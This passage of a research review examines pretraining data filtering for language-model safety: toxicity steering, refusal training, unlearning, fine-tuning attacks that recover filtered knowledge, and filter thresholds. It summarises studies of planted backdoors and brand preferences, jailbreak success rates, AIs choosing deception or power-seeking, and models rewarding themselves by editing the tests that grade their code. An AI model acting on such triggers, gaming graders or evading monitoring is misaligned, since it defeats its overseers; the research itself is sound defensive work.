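The team then tried several ways to make the models less toxic. *Steering* shifts a model's activations away from the toxic direction while it generates text. *Preference training* (DPO) trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers. The table gives the average toxicity of the models' continuations of one set of prompts, on a scale from 0 to 100. It also gives their loss on ordinary web text, where higher is worse.

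| Treatment after pretraining | Toxicity, clean data | Loss, clean data | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 2.62 |
| Prompt asking for respectful output | 32.1 | 2.62 | 29.1 | 2.62 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 2.68 | 37.6 | 2.71 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 2.71 | 27.5 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 2.85 |
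| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 3.23 |

Without treatment, the model trained with 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model. After every treatment it was less toxic, though the difference was tiny after supervised fine-tuning.

Comparing the two models at the same steering strength overstates the 4chan model's advantage, because steering also damaged its general ability more. It is fairer to compare them at similar losses, such as the 4chan model with medium steering (2.85) and the clean model with strong steering (2.88). The 4chan model is then far less toxic on these prompts, at 8.2 against 19.8, but slightly more toxic on a second set, at 14.3 against 13.3. Its advantage is clearer with weak steering, where it has a lower loss than the clean model with medium steering and is less toxic on both sets.

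The team's closest test of refusal used an automated attack that searches for wording to make a model comply with harmful requests. Without steering, the attack succeeded on 80% of 200 requests to the clean model and 82% to the other model. With strong steering, it succeeded on 46% and 38.5% respectively, but with so few requests that 7.5-point difference could easily be due to chance.

These results are weak evidence about the smaller amounts of harmful text that a filter removes. The best amount of 4chan data was 10%, about two billion tokens, whereas harmful documents make up only 0.1% of the example corpus even before filtering. The "clean" data also contained some toxic text, since Mendu and colleagues put toxic pages at 2.1% of C4. Li's team therefore compared a corpus with a little toxic text to corpora with a great deal of it. They didn't test whether a model understands toxicity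 less well when a filter cuts toxic text from 2% to 0.1%. Longpre's experiment with the strictest filter comes closer to testing this. Li and colleagues advise developers to find the right amount by experiment.

### Refusing a subject the model has never seen

Rathi and Radford trained filtered models to refuse particular requests, which neither of those studies did. They took their 1.8-billion-parameter models, pretrained on data filtered to remove medical text, and fine-tuned each one to decline common health questions in one sentence and follow other instructions normally. The other instructions were worded similarly to the health questions, so a model had to tell the two apart by subject. They repeated the fine-tuning with three random seeds and tested the models on new examples of both kinds.

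The model trained with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of other instructions, whereas the recognition argument predicts that filtered models would do worse. The model trained with loss masking refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered one and also kept answering the other instructions. Only the document-filtered model did badly, refusing the unrelated instructions almost as often as the health questions.

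Rathi and Radford's explanation is that a model can learn this task by distinguishing material it has trained on from material it hasn't. A model that has never trained on medical terms can refuse them because they are unfamiliar. This doesn't work for toxic text, because a model trained on filtered text has still seen most of the words in an insult in other contexts. Rathi and Radford therefore see no conflict with Longpre's and Li's results. If they are right, filtering makes a model worse at recognising harm mainly when it targets dispositions, and much less when it targets hazardous knowledge.

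The document-filtered model's failure is harder to explain. When Rathi and Radford fitted a simple classifier to each model's activations, it separated medical from other text almost as well in the filtered models as in the unfiltered one, and the gap shrank as the models grew. The document-filtered model apparently had the information it needed, but refusal training didn't teach it to use that information properly. When the models learned to refuse with a single marker instead of a sentence, the document-filtered model rarely refused unrelated instructions. Its excessive refusals therefore depended at least partly on the form of the refusal, which fits the evidence that recognising harm and refusing it are separable.

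A model that refuses unfamiliar text also can't use unfamiliarity to tell topics apart within the removed field, because everything there is unfamiliar. Rathi and Radford trained a classifier on the activations of small models (61 million parameters) to tell neurology papers from infectious disease papers. It did much worse with the token-filtered models than with the unfiltered or document-filtered ones.

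Developers often need a model to make that kind of distinction, for example by explaining how to can beans safely at home but refusing to explain how to produce botulinum toxin. A model that knows nothing about either subject may answer both questions or refuse both. It might also refuse harmless questions about other subjects that are rare in its training data, such as the history of a small town. The experiment used ordinary instructions, so it doesn't rule this out.

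### Filtering alone, and filtering with explanations

Maini and colleagues tested how often models refuse harmful requests. They pretrained versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter model on different text, gave them post-training that included safety examples, and then fine-tuned them on school mathematics problems. Such harmless fine-tuning can make a model refuse less often. The model pretrained on unfiltered text complied with 1.6% of harmful requests after safety training and 38.8% after the mathematics fine-tuning.

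The table uses the team's harm scores (0 is safe) and shows how often each version complied after the mathematics training. From the third row on, each row adds something to the one above.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests the model complied with |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only documents scored 0 | 43.8% |
| Plus rewritten versions of documents scored 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| Plus refusal dialogues based on documents scored 4 or 5 | 25.1% |
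| Plus moral lessons based on those dialogues | 23.0% |

Filtering alone raised compliance by five points. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model which has never seen unsafe patterns doesn't learn how to respond to them. The result is weak support for this recognition argument, because the paper gives no margin of error for the five points and the filter was extreme. It removed every document above the lowest score, including many that were only mildly sensitive, using a classifier that makes many errors of both kinds. The rise in compliance could therefore come from wrong removals as much as from correct ones. Ordinary filtering is also much milder. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) describes most pretraining filters as simple rules that remove a small amount of harmful text.

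For the third row, a language model rewrote each sensitive document as something like a classroom lesson or a podcast that explained the harm. The model trained on these versions saw almost none of the original harmful text, only what the classifier missed, yet it complied less often than the model trained on all of it. This suggests that a model can learn to handle harm from text that explains it, without training on the harmful documents. Training another model on the unfiltered text plus the rewritten versions would show whether removing the originals helped.

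The additions didn't make the model refuse indiscriminately. On 300 harmless requests that sounded harmful, the model with the full set of changes was at least as helpful as the one pretrained on unfiltered text.

### Text that discusses harm and text that enacts it

Rewriting harmful documents takes a lot of computing power, and Maini's team generated about 100 billion tokens this way. But the web already contains many pages that explain harm, such as a history of American riots or a clinical guideline on eating disorders. Mendu and colleagues class these pages as topical rather than toxic.

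For a filter that targets dispositions, topical pages may be the most damaging to remove by mistake. An insult on a forum is an unlabelled example of abuse. A news report about the insult may quote it, identify its target and explain why people objected, which gives a model both the example and a judgement of it. Counter-speech and safety advice also show how to respond. Removing such pages prevents little harm and takes away the text that best teaches a model to recognise it.

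A filter that removes much of the toxic text can still make a model's behaviour worse if it removes a larger share of the topical text. In the hate and violence category, Mendu and colleagues classed 0.3% of FineWeb pages as toxic and 3.5% as topical. That is 3,000 toxic and 35,000 topical pages per million, so about 8% of the pages on the subject are toxic. Suppose a cruder filter than theirs removes 44% of the toxic pages, matching their classifier's recall in this category, but also removes 80% of the topical ones. That leaves 1,680 toxic pages and 7,000 topical ones, and the toxic share rises to 19%. By the frequency formula used for backdoors, a model continuing a passage on this subject would produce abuse more than twice as often as it would without the filter. If the filter had kept every topical page, the toxic share would have fallen to under 5%.

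The toxic share rises whenever a filter removes a larger share of the topical pages than of the toxic ones. The 80% figure is invented, but a word list could plausibly have this effect. News reports and advice pages tend to name a harm outright, while people who take part in it often use slang or disguised spellings. Stranisci and colleagues cite research on online platforms that kept drug marketing but removed harm-reduction advice about drug use.

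No one has directly tested how much topical text matters. Mendu and colleagues planned to train a model on data filtered by their categories but hadn't done so when they published. A developer could train one model without the toxic pages, a second without an equal number of tokens from topical pages, and a third without an equal number from unrelated pages. Comparing how well the three recognise and refuse harmful requests after the same post-training would separate the effect of removing toxic pages from the effect of losing topical ones.

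### Three example documents

Annotators in Stranisci and colleagues' audit weighed the harm of keeping a sentence against the harm of removing it. For example, they objected to keeping an advertisement for cannabis sweets, and to removing another sentence because that would lose "some political points of view". The audit also shows that removing some documents would weaken a model's ability to recognise harm more than removing others.

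One of Mendu's toxic examples is a page of advice on how to vomit quickly and quietly, apparently from a website about soundproofing. Removing it is correct because it could help someone hide an eating disorder. If the recognition argument is right, a model that has never seen such a page might treat a user's request for the same advice as a household problem. But a clinical guide that lists secret vomiting among the warning signs of an eating disorder makes the connection explicit, which the toxic page probably doesn't. Removing the toxic page therefore does little harm to recognition if the filter keeps the guide, but the model may miss the warning sign altogether if the filter removes both because they share a vocabulary.

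The second document is an imagined news report about a politician who used a coded insult for an ethnic minority, the kind of page that Mendu's classifier most often flagged by mistake. Keeping the report carries some risk, because a model can learn the insult from it. But the insult is made of ordinary words, and the report may be one of the few documents that explain what it means. A model trained without the report would have little basis for refusing to put the phrase on a banner. Removing a report that quoted the phrase without explaining it would matter less.

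The third is a real page that Maini and colleagues rewrote. It is the caption of a postcard showing the bodies of Black men lynched in Duluth, Minnesota, in 1920, and it notes that such postcards were popular souvenirs. The caption contains no abuse and no explicit condemnation. In the rewritten version, a parent explains to a child that lynching was a terrible wrong rooted in racism. This adds the missing judgement, but the opening of the conversation mentions neither Duluth nor 1920. Suppose a user then asks for a cheerful souvenir postcard with the words "Duluth, 1920". The wording is not abusive, so a model can recognise the request as cruel only if it knows what happened there.

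## Which of the two errors can later training repair?

If a developer discovers after pretraining that the filter removed the Duluth caption, they can still train the model on it. They can also train the model to answer questions about fraud differently if they find that the filter missed a thousand threads encouraging it. If later training reliably repaired one of these two errors, developers could set the filter's threshold to allow more of that error in exchange for fewer of the other.

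Whether later training can repair an error depends on what the filter targets as well as on which error it is. This is because later training is fairly good at changing common behaviour and adding knowledge, but bad at deleting knowledge.

### Missed text that shapes behaviour

Graf and colleagues found that ordinary post-training removed much of a planted preference. They pretrained models on comments that favoured one brand over its rival, then used supervised fine-tuning on general chat and safety examples with no planted text. The table shows the rise in preference for the favoured brand, in percentage points, before and after this fine-tuning.

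| Parameters | Lowest dose, before | Lowest dose, after | Highest dose, before | Highest dose, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 1.8 | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 3.1 | 20.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 4.2 | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 1.5 | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 2.3 | 19.0 | 2.6 |

After fine-tuning, about 40% of the shift from the highest dose remained in the smallest model, and under 15% remained in the two largest. At lower doses, about a fifth remained in the largest model. A hundredfold change in dose had almost no effect on that model's shift after fine-tuning, and the remaining two or three points could be chance, since each pair of brands had only 20 test questions. When the planted comments had no "User" and "Assistant" labels, making them more like natural text, the largest model ended up 0.3 points below the clean one.

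Part of this fall may come from a change in the test's format. Before fine-tuning, the test questions had the same format as the planted comments. Afterwards they had the chat format of the fine-tuning data, so a preference could have survived in the old format without showing up in the new one.

Tice and colleagues found that differences from pretraining lasted much better. They post-trained their models on 2.15 million conversations, then on 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers, with safety examples in both. Before post-training, the model pretrained on unfiltered text chose the misaligned option 45% of the time. Afterwards it still did so 34% of the time, even with a standing instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless. Under the same conditions, the model pretrained with extra documents about well-behaved AIs did so 9% of the time.

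Post-training made the model with the extra favourable documents slightly worse. Tice and colleagues think this happened because the safety examples were mostly about dangerous requests and toxic text, while the test was about deception and power-seeking.

The model pretrained with extra documents about misaligned AIs behaved better after post-training than the model pretrained on unfiltered data. The team suggests that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. But when such documents came only late in training, they increased misaligned choices, and the increase lasted through post-training. A document the filter misses may therefore do more lasting damage in the final phase of training than earlier.

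In the agent experiment by Hu and colleagues, post-training made the planted behaviour more visible. The attacker's command hardly ever appeared straight after pretraining, because the model hadn't yet learned the chat format it would use as an agent. Supervised fine-tuning taught it that format, and the attack's success rate on the largest model with the ordinary trigger rose to about 92%. Two further stages of clean training barely changed that rate. A developer who tested for the command only before fine-tuning would have found almost nothing, and ordinary performance tests did not reveal it at any stage.

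These results are compatible if post-training mainly corrects behaviour in the situations its examples cover. In the frequency formula, post-training adds normal continuations for ordinary conversations but none for contexts with a secret trigger. Tice's questions about power-seeking AIs fall in between, because they use plain language but the post-training data hardly touched on the subject. When Souly's team trained on examples that directly corrected a planted behaviour, most or all of it disappeared.

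The form of the text probably matters too. In Hu's experiment, documents that stated the planted rule as a fact were much more effective than documents that showed sample conversations. Hu's team suggests that clean conversations can overwrite a learned pattern of reply without contradicting a learned belief. Graf's comments were also sample exchanges, so their effect may have faded for the same reason. Tice's documents described AIs in articles, lectures and stories, which is closer to stating a fact.

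This doesn't explain the effect of model size. Larger models lost more of Graf's preference but kept more of Hu's backdoor.

Most accidental misses should be among the easier errors to repair. A thread encouraging fraud has no trigger, and developers can easily write post-training examples about fraud. But they have to know what needs correcting, because a tendency that no example addresses may survive, as the choices in Tice's test largely did.

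Catching more harmful text might not make a model's safety more durable. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned several of the models that Maini's team had pretrained on filtered text, to test whether their safety training would hold. These models didn't consistently resist the fine-tuning better than models pretrained on unfiltered text. O'Brien's team suspects that filtering gives lasting protection against precise knowledge, which comes from a small part of the corpus, but not against general tendencies such as toxicity.

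### Missed hazardous knowledge

Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests. It doesn't necessarily remove the facts the model would have used to answer, so a reworded request may still draw them out.

Unlearning methods are meant to remove the knowledge itself. Rathi and Radford tested one called Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which pushes the model's internal activations on medical text towards a random direction while keeping its activations on other text steady. They used it to change three of the 32 layers in their largest model, which left in place whatever the other 29 had learned.

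Training on harmless text gives the clearest sign that unlearning can leave knowledge in a model. O'Brien and colleagues took their unfiltered model and applied circuit breaking, which trains small add-on components to scramble the model's processing of hazardous biology. This lowered scores on the biology proxy about as much as filtering did. The team then trained the circuit-broken and filtered models on general Wikipedia articles. The circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores didn't change. The articles taught the filtered models nothing measurable about the subject, so the circuit-broken model must still have had the knowledge before this training.

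Rathi and Radford's results support the same conclusion. Immediately after unlearning, their model was much worse at predicting medical text than the filtered models. When they trained it on medical text, it improved steeply almost at once. The filtered models improved more gradually, as one would expect if they had to learn the material.

Hiding knowledge may still be worthwhile if users can reach the model only through the developer's service. The developer can then add refusal training, unlearning and monitoring, although determined users sometimes get round all of these. Circuit breaking made up for a weakness of filtering by making the model worse at using hazardous facts supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues got their best overall results by combining filtering with circuit breaking, but no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the facts.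 Anyone can mount that attack on an open-weight model, and the developer can't recall the copies.

### How much training brings the knowledge back

O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore the missing knowledge by training their filtered models on 24,453 papers from the target area. The models substantially resisted this training through 10,000 updates and about 300 million tokens, or two passes through the papers. Earlier safeguards added after pretraining had failed within several hundred updates or fewer.

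The test stopped at 300 million tokens, so it doesn't show how much training would overcome the model's resistance. A better-designed attack might succeed sooner. The training took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors. O'Brien's team thinks good training material would be harder for an attacker to get than the computing power. The papers and test questions the team used came from a benchmark family that had cost more than $200,000 to create.

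Rathi and Radford instead measured how much medical text a model needed before it predicted such text as well as the unfiltered model. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained on filtered documents needed 1.5 times as many tokens as the model that had undergone unlearning. The model trained with loss masking needed three times as many, and the one trained with token removal needed 13 times as many. As models grew, the unlearned ones lost their resistance to retraining faster than the filtered ones.

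*DETER* tested whether a developer can do better by actively suppressing a subject during pretraining. It trained models on web text after a filter had removed the most medical fifth. After every 50 ordinary updates, the models received one update in the opposite direction, which made them worse at predicting the most clearly medical of the removed documents. The table shows results for the largest models, which have about a billion parameters. The last column gives the rise in loss, compared with an unfiltered model, on the correct answers to biology exam questions.

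| Method | Medical tokens needed to match the unfiltered model | Damage to biology |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | +0.44 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million | +1.13 |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million | +1.01 |
| Document filtering with suppression | 2.09 million | +0.59 |

Suppression raised the amount of training an attacker needed about twentyfold, and it damaged the model's knowledge of biology less than RMU or token filtering did. The increase was about threefold at 113 million parameters and grew with model size. But by the end of the attack, the suppressed model was no better protected than the token-filtered one on medical exam questions.

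These figures aren't directly comparable with O'Brien's 300 million tokens. A hundred thousand tokens is roughly the length of a novel, which is too little to teach a model medicine. It is enough to teach the model how research articles are worded, which makes them much easier to predict. The unfiltered model was also a fairly weak baseline, because it had trained on web pages rather than on a collection of medical papers. O'Brien's team tested whether models could answer questions about the subject, which is closer to what matters for misuse.

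The comparisons within each study are more reliable, and in both, filtering leaves less to recover than unlearning does. The size of the advantage is less certain. Token removal required almost nine times as much medical text as document filtering by Rathi and Radford's figures, but about twice as much in *DETER*. The two studies used different model sizes and removed different amounts of text.

None of these experiments varied the number of missed documents. A model that learned something from missed documents presumably needs less training to learn the rest of what the filter removed, but nobody knows how much less.

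Suppression might also undo some of what a model learns from missed documents, although the method never uses those documents. In *DETER*, training against a small set of removed documents also made the models worse at predicting medical papers and answering medical questions. A developer who notices a poor filter partway through pretraining could still try suppression. At 521 million parameters, starting 60% of the way through gave slightly more resistance than starting at the beginning, but it hurt biology performance more. A wrongly removed document becomes a bigger problem if it ends up in the suppression set, because the model then trains against harmless material instead of just not seeing it.

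### Putting back what the filter wrongly removed

If an attacker can't easily restore filtered knowledge by training a model on 300 million tokens of biology papers, a developer who removed too much biology may also find it hard to restore.

The developer, however, already has the removed documents, whereas an attacker has to find or write suitable material. The developer also has far more computing power. The 300 million tokens were about 0.05% of the text O'Brien's models had trained on. In the example corpus, the filter wrongly removed about 5 billion tokens, and training on all of them would increase pretraining compute by 1%.

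Separating the harmless documents from the harmful ones is harder. The example filter removed about 4.1 million harmless documents and 402,000 harmful ones. If the developer ran a second, more expensive scorer on the removed documents, also with a recall of 98% and a false-positive rate of 1%, it would return nearly all the harmless documents. It would also return about 8,000 harmful ones, roughly doubling the number of misses. Because the removed documents are only 1.1% of the corpus, the second scorer could cost about 90 times as much per document as the first and still cost the same in total.

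The second scorer would probably repeat some of the first one's mistakes. It would classify the basketball article as harmless, but might remove the explanation of a phlebovirus again. It would then mostly restore the documents whose loss mattered least.

Training on the returned documents can also affect the model's other abilities. Tice and colleagues added 500 million tokens about well-behaved AIs in a final round of training, mixed with an equal amount of earlier data to limit forgetting. After post-training, the model scored 47% on MMLU, compared with 53% for the unfiltered model. The team trained each version only once, so some of the gap could be due to chance, but the developer should check for a similar loss.

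Rathi and Radford suggest that a developer could offer the public a filtered model and give trusted users a version further trained on the removed material. They say this retraining would be reasonably efficient for the developer but still quite expensive for an attacker. The appendix they cite supports this only indirectly, because it covers just their test of delayed filtering. They didn't train a filtered model on the removed documents at the end.

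The fine-tuning experiment is closer to what the developer would do, but it measured how well a model predicted medical text. It doesn't show whether a model would retain a few rare facts that each appear in only a handful of documents. To test a repair properly, a developer would train a filtered model on the wrongly removed documents alone, then check whether its harmless knowledge returned without raising its score on hazardous questions.

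A developer can use search to give a model access to removed information without retraining it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest connecting the model to a database of sensitive knowledge only for trusted users. If the filter wrongly removed harmless documents, the developer could make those searchable for everyone. The model would then have to run a search and read some extra text whenever a user asked about the subject, instead of being trained on it once.

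The evidence for this repair is encouraging but narrow. O'Brien's filtered models did well when the prompt contained a paper's abstract, but the team had asked for questions that a non-expert could easily answer from the abstract. A doctor's question might require combining several papers with background knowledge the model lacks. Rathi and Radford didn't test whether search helps less after token removal, but it might, because a model that has never read medical terms may not understand the page it finds.

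### Recognising harm, and when a model has to learn it

In the remaining case, the model is worse at recognising harm because the filter removed text that would have taught it to do so. Adding such text in later training should help if a model can learn good judgement at any stage.

Minder and colleagues tested the effect of timing. They pretrained five models of 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. For three of them, they added a short first-person comment to about a tenth of the documents. Each comment judged the preceding text by a written set of principles, which they call a constitution. One model trained on these comments throughout pretraining, another only in the final phase, and a third did both. The other two models were baselines without comments. One trained normally, and the other got no training signal from documents scored as harmful, which amounts to filtering them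 out. All five then had the same post-training.

The best time for the comments depended on the goal:

- For refusing harmful requests when someone tries to trick the model, late comments were enough. They worked at least as well as comments throughout pretraining, and every model with comments did better than both baselines.
- For applying the principles, early comments mattered. Late ones barely improved answers to questions about the constitution and didn't reduce risky choices in unfamiliar moral dilemmas.

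On those dilemmas, early comments had an advantage of about 19 percentage points over late ones, but only about four in smaller models trained on a fifth as much text. More safety examples in post-training didn't close the gap between early and late comments. As the share of these examples was varied from none to 60%, resistance to harmful requests improved sharply up to a share of around 5% and then levelled off, while scores on the principles and dilemmas hardly changed.

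The filtered baseline did no better than the ordinary one on the dilemmas, and both ranked learning and creativity above truthfulness and justice. The filter excluded every document that the SafeLM classifier scored 3 or higher, and a different classifier or threshold might give a different result.

In another comparison, which bears more directly on lost recognition, Minder and colleagues trained the smaller models with the comments but removed the training signal from the harmful documents themselves. Scores on the constitution fell back close to the ordinary baseline. This was a single run at small scale, but it suggests that a model may learn more from harmful text and commentary together than from the commentary alone. If so, adding explanations after filtering wouldn't fully make up for the removed text.

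Other evidence on timing is mixed. Minder and colleagues cite Sam and colleagues (2026) as finding that earlier safety interventions produce more robust models. Tice and colleagues, however, got most of the benefit of text about well-behaved AIs by adding it only at the very end. After post-training, that model chose the misaligned option 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for a model trained with such text throughout.

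The two teams' training materials may explain the difference. Tice's documents showed AIs facing the same kinds of choices as the test questions, so a model could apply them directly. Minder's comments were about ordinary web pages, and the model had to carry the principles over to dilemmas its training never targeted. Late training may be enough to teach a particular kind of choice but not broader judgement.

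Further training can also weaken late repairs. When Minder and colleagues trained their finished models on 60,000 chemistry examples, the share of plain harmful requests that succeeded rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples brought it back to about 2%. The rise also occurred in the models with early comments, although they still did better on the principles and dilemmas. A developer who relies on late training for refusals therefore has to repeat some of it whenever they train the model on something new.

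None of these experiments measured how much recognition a model had lost to filtering and then tried to restore it. The table's entry for lost recognition is therefore the least certain.

| Error | Can later training repair it? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Missed text that shapes behaviour | Mostly, for common behaviour | The developer has to know which tendency to correct, and triggered behaviour can survive |
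| Missed hazardous knowledge | It can hide the knowledge but rarely deletes it | Anyone with the weights can fine-tune the model to recover it |
| Wrongly removed knowledge | Probably, by further training or search | Sorting harmless documents from harmful ones, especially near the target |
| Lost ability to recognise harm | Refusals yes, broader judgement perhaps not | Judgement in unfamiliar situations may depend on early training |

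## Should filters for dispositions and for hazardous knowledge use different thresholds?

Later training can usually correct a common tendency but rarely deletes hazardous knowledge, which suggests that filters for the two targets should tolerate different errors. O'Brien and colleagues have a hypothesis that would explain why later training affects the two differently.

They suspect that the argument that models must understand harm to resist it applies only to tendencies such as toxicity or complying with harmful requests, which a model can show without precise knowledge. Scientific and engineering facts are precise and come from a small part of the corpus, so a filter can remove their source.

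### The test on Maini's models

To test this, O'Brien and colleagues took two 1.7-billion-parameter models from Maini and colleagues, one pretrained on unfiltered text and the other on text filtered for toxic and harmful content. Both had been post-trained with safety examples. They then made three more versions of each model, one with circuit breaking, one with a strengthened form of circuit breaking, and one further trained on answers that complied with harmful requests but got the details wrong.

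They attacked all eight models in five ways. One attack put examples of compliance in the prompt, another searched for text that would make a model comply, and a third altered the model's internal activations. The other two were forms of fine-tuning, with five passes through 3,900 harmful requests and compliant answers. GPT-4o then judged the models' answers to 250 new requests.

On average, the filtered versions were only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning than the unfiltered ones and much more vulnerable to examples in the prompt. Circuit breaking helped, but training on wrong details mostly didn't. With 250 requests, a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about six percentage points, so a slight difference between two models could be due to chance.

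The results fit the hypothesis, but the biology models differ in several ways that weaken the comparison. They were four times as large, had no safety training, were tested on factual questions and used a different filter. Maini's classifier also misses many harmful documents and wrongly removes many harmless ones, so a poor filter could explain part of the result. A cleaner test would filter one corpus for both targets with equally accurate scorers.

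The fine-tuning result also has a simpler explanation. All 3,900 examples teach the same thing, compliance, whereas biology papers contain thousands of separate facts, and a paper about one virus teaches little about another. An attacker would therefore need far more text to restore the knowledge than to restore the tendency to comply, even if the model had originally learned each from equally few documents.

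### What the hypothesis implies for thresholds

The marginal rule removes a document when its probability of harm exceeds *w*/(*w* + *h*), where *w* is the loss from one more wrong removal and *h* is the harm from one more miss. If missing a document on hazardous biology is as bad as 200 wrong removals, the threshold is 0.5%. For dispositions, *h* is smaller because harmless text dilutes the effect of each miss and post-training corrects much of what remains. The loss *w* is also larger, because many borderline documents explain why something is harmful. If a miss is only twice as bad as a wrong removal, the threshold is 33%. These ratios are invented to illustrate how far apart the two thresholds could be.

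In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) report an experiment that supports setting knowledge filters for high recall. They trained 800-million-parameter models on 16 billion tokens of general text, plus about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. When half the data had no labels, the filter let the unlabelled documents on these subjects through. The filtered models then predicted text on the removed subjects as well as an unfiltered model does after 85% of its training, so catching half the documents achieved very little. The experiment doesn't show how quickly protection improves as recall rises from 50% to 100%.

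Whether wrong removals are tolerable depends on which documents are lost. O'Brien's team used a language model to label web pages, and told it to count borderline texts as hazardous and to lean towards that label for technical text about COVID. Their preference for removing too much so affected the labels as well as the threshold. The documents their filter removed included a news report on oil prices that mentioned the Omicron variant and a paper on blood cells from patients with hepatitis B. Losing the oil report matters very little, but the paper may be hard to replace.

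*DETER* gives a rough measure of the damage to a neighbouring field. Removing the most medical fifth of the corpus raised the loss on medical questions by 1.24 to 1.39, depending on model size. It raised the loss on biology questions by 0.30 to 0.49, about a quarter to a third as much, and hardly changed the loss on other subjects. A developer could therefore accept many wrong removals far from the target and fewer close to it. If wrongly removing the hepatitis paper is 20 times as bad as wrongly removing the oil report, and a miss is still as bad as wrongly removing 200 oil reports, the threshold for removing such papers rises from 0.5% to 9%.

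Some targets have a clearer boundary. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models that predict missing parts of protein sequences instead of text, and they could select viral proteins by their biological classification. Removing all viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at predicting them and left the loss on other proteins practically unchanged. But any decline on viral proteins counts as success in this experiment, including one that would hinder vaccine research.

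For dispositions, the hypothesis favours setting a higher threshold and spending money on good text rather than on more filtering. Tice and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about stories of misaligned AI. After they added text about well-behaved AIs, filtering brought only marginal gains in most settings, and none when they added that text in an extra round at the end of training. They judged the gains too small to justify the complexity of filtering and the risk of losing useful data.

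In the same experiments, filtering had a much larger effect when the team added no good text, so filtering and adding good text partly substitute for each other. A developer who can't produce millions of good documents therefore has more reason to filter. Rathi and Radford are also more optimistic about filtering for dispositions. They expect their results on medical knowledge to extend to filters for character traits and for stories about misaligned AI, although they haven't tested this.

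### Few documents or many

Filtering should depend on whether a model learns something from a few documents or from many, which only partly matches the division between dispositions and knowledge. A backdoor is a disposition that a few hundred documents can plant. The programming skill that helps a model exploit software flaws is knowledge, and it comes from millions of ordinary documents.

| | Source concentrated in few documents | Source spread through the corpus |
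|---|---|---|
| **Knowledge** | Details of one dangerous laboratory method: use a low threshold | Programming skill that also helps with hacking: filtering does little |
| **Disposition** | A habit tied to a trigger or one forum: look for clusters of similar documents | Rudeness or readiness to comply: use a high threshold and add good text |

A low threshold is no answer to concentrated dispositions, because the documents that teach them may look harmless one at a time.

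A model may also be able to infer removed knowledge from related material. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, studied Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences whose developers excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms from its training data. After 50 training updates on related species, it predicted sequences from an unseen species about as well as harmless sequences from its original training data. Transfer was much weaker between more distant relatives, and in one test 2,000 updates brought no significant improvement.

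If pretraining works the same way, removing text on one organism while keeping text on its close relatives achieves little, and the filter needs a broader target. But broadening it helps only up to a point. Wei's team also fitted a simple formula to Evo 2's internal activations, without fine-tuning the model. The formula predicted the effects of mutations in human viruses about as well as a model trained on unfiltered data, so some of the relevant information had evidently come from the permitted sequences.

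That comparison used a different kind of model, because no unfiltered Evo 2 was available. Maiwald's team trained both versions of each model and found a larger effect. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, those trained without viral proteins improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of viral mutations. That improvement must have come from other proteins, so no threshold on viral documents could remove it. Both studies concern biological sequences, in which related organisms share long stretches through common ancestry, so filtered knowledge may be harder to infer from the remaining documents in a text dataset.

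### Documents that teach both a skill and a tendency

Some documents could harm a model in both ways. Let *p*₁ be the probability that a document teaches hazardous knowledge and *M*₁ the damage if it does, and let *p*₂ and *M*₂ be the same for a bad disposition. Let *V* be how much more useful the document is than its replacement. Assuming the two harms simply add up, the developer should remove the document when

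*p*₁ × *M*₁ + *p*₂ × *M*₂ > *V*.

Suppose *V* is 1, *M*₁ is 100 and *M*₂ is 2. Separate filters would have thresholds of 1% for knowledge and 50% for dispositions. A document with probabilities of 0.8% and 30% passes both, but its expected damage is 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4, which is more than *V*, so the developer should remove it. If the document instead teaches a model to recognise bad behaviour, the second term can be negative. If that term is −0.5, the total is 0.3 and the developer should keep the document.

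A research paper on how models exploit flawed rewards, for example by editing the tests that grade their code, could teach a model where graders are weak and also that AIs tend to cheat. A general account adds little to the risk from knowing graders' weaknesses, because the idea is widely known and a capable model could work it out. It may also make a model less inclined to cheat if it explains why cheating is wrong. Long transcripts of models cheating are riskier because they give examples of the behaviour. Details of how a particular developer monitors its models are also riskier, because they are precise and come from few documents. Rathi and Radford mention information about monitoring and about honeypots (staged chances to misbehave) as possible targets for a filter. Removing all papers on reward exploitation would leave a model less useful for safety research, so it makes sense to keep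 the general account and apply the low threshold to the operational details.

Developers should remove an extremist manual that combines recruitment with instructions for attacks, because it is likely to both harm a model's dispositions and teach it hazardous knowledge, and it has little value. A historian's article that quotes the manual is harder to judge. If it quotes only slogans, the article should stay, because the surrounding analysis probably helps a model recognise them. If it reproduces the instructions, the risk of teaching hazardous knowledge can justify removing the article, however critical the historian is. Removing only the instructions would preserve the analysis.

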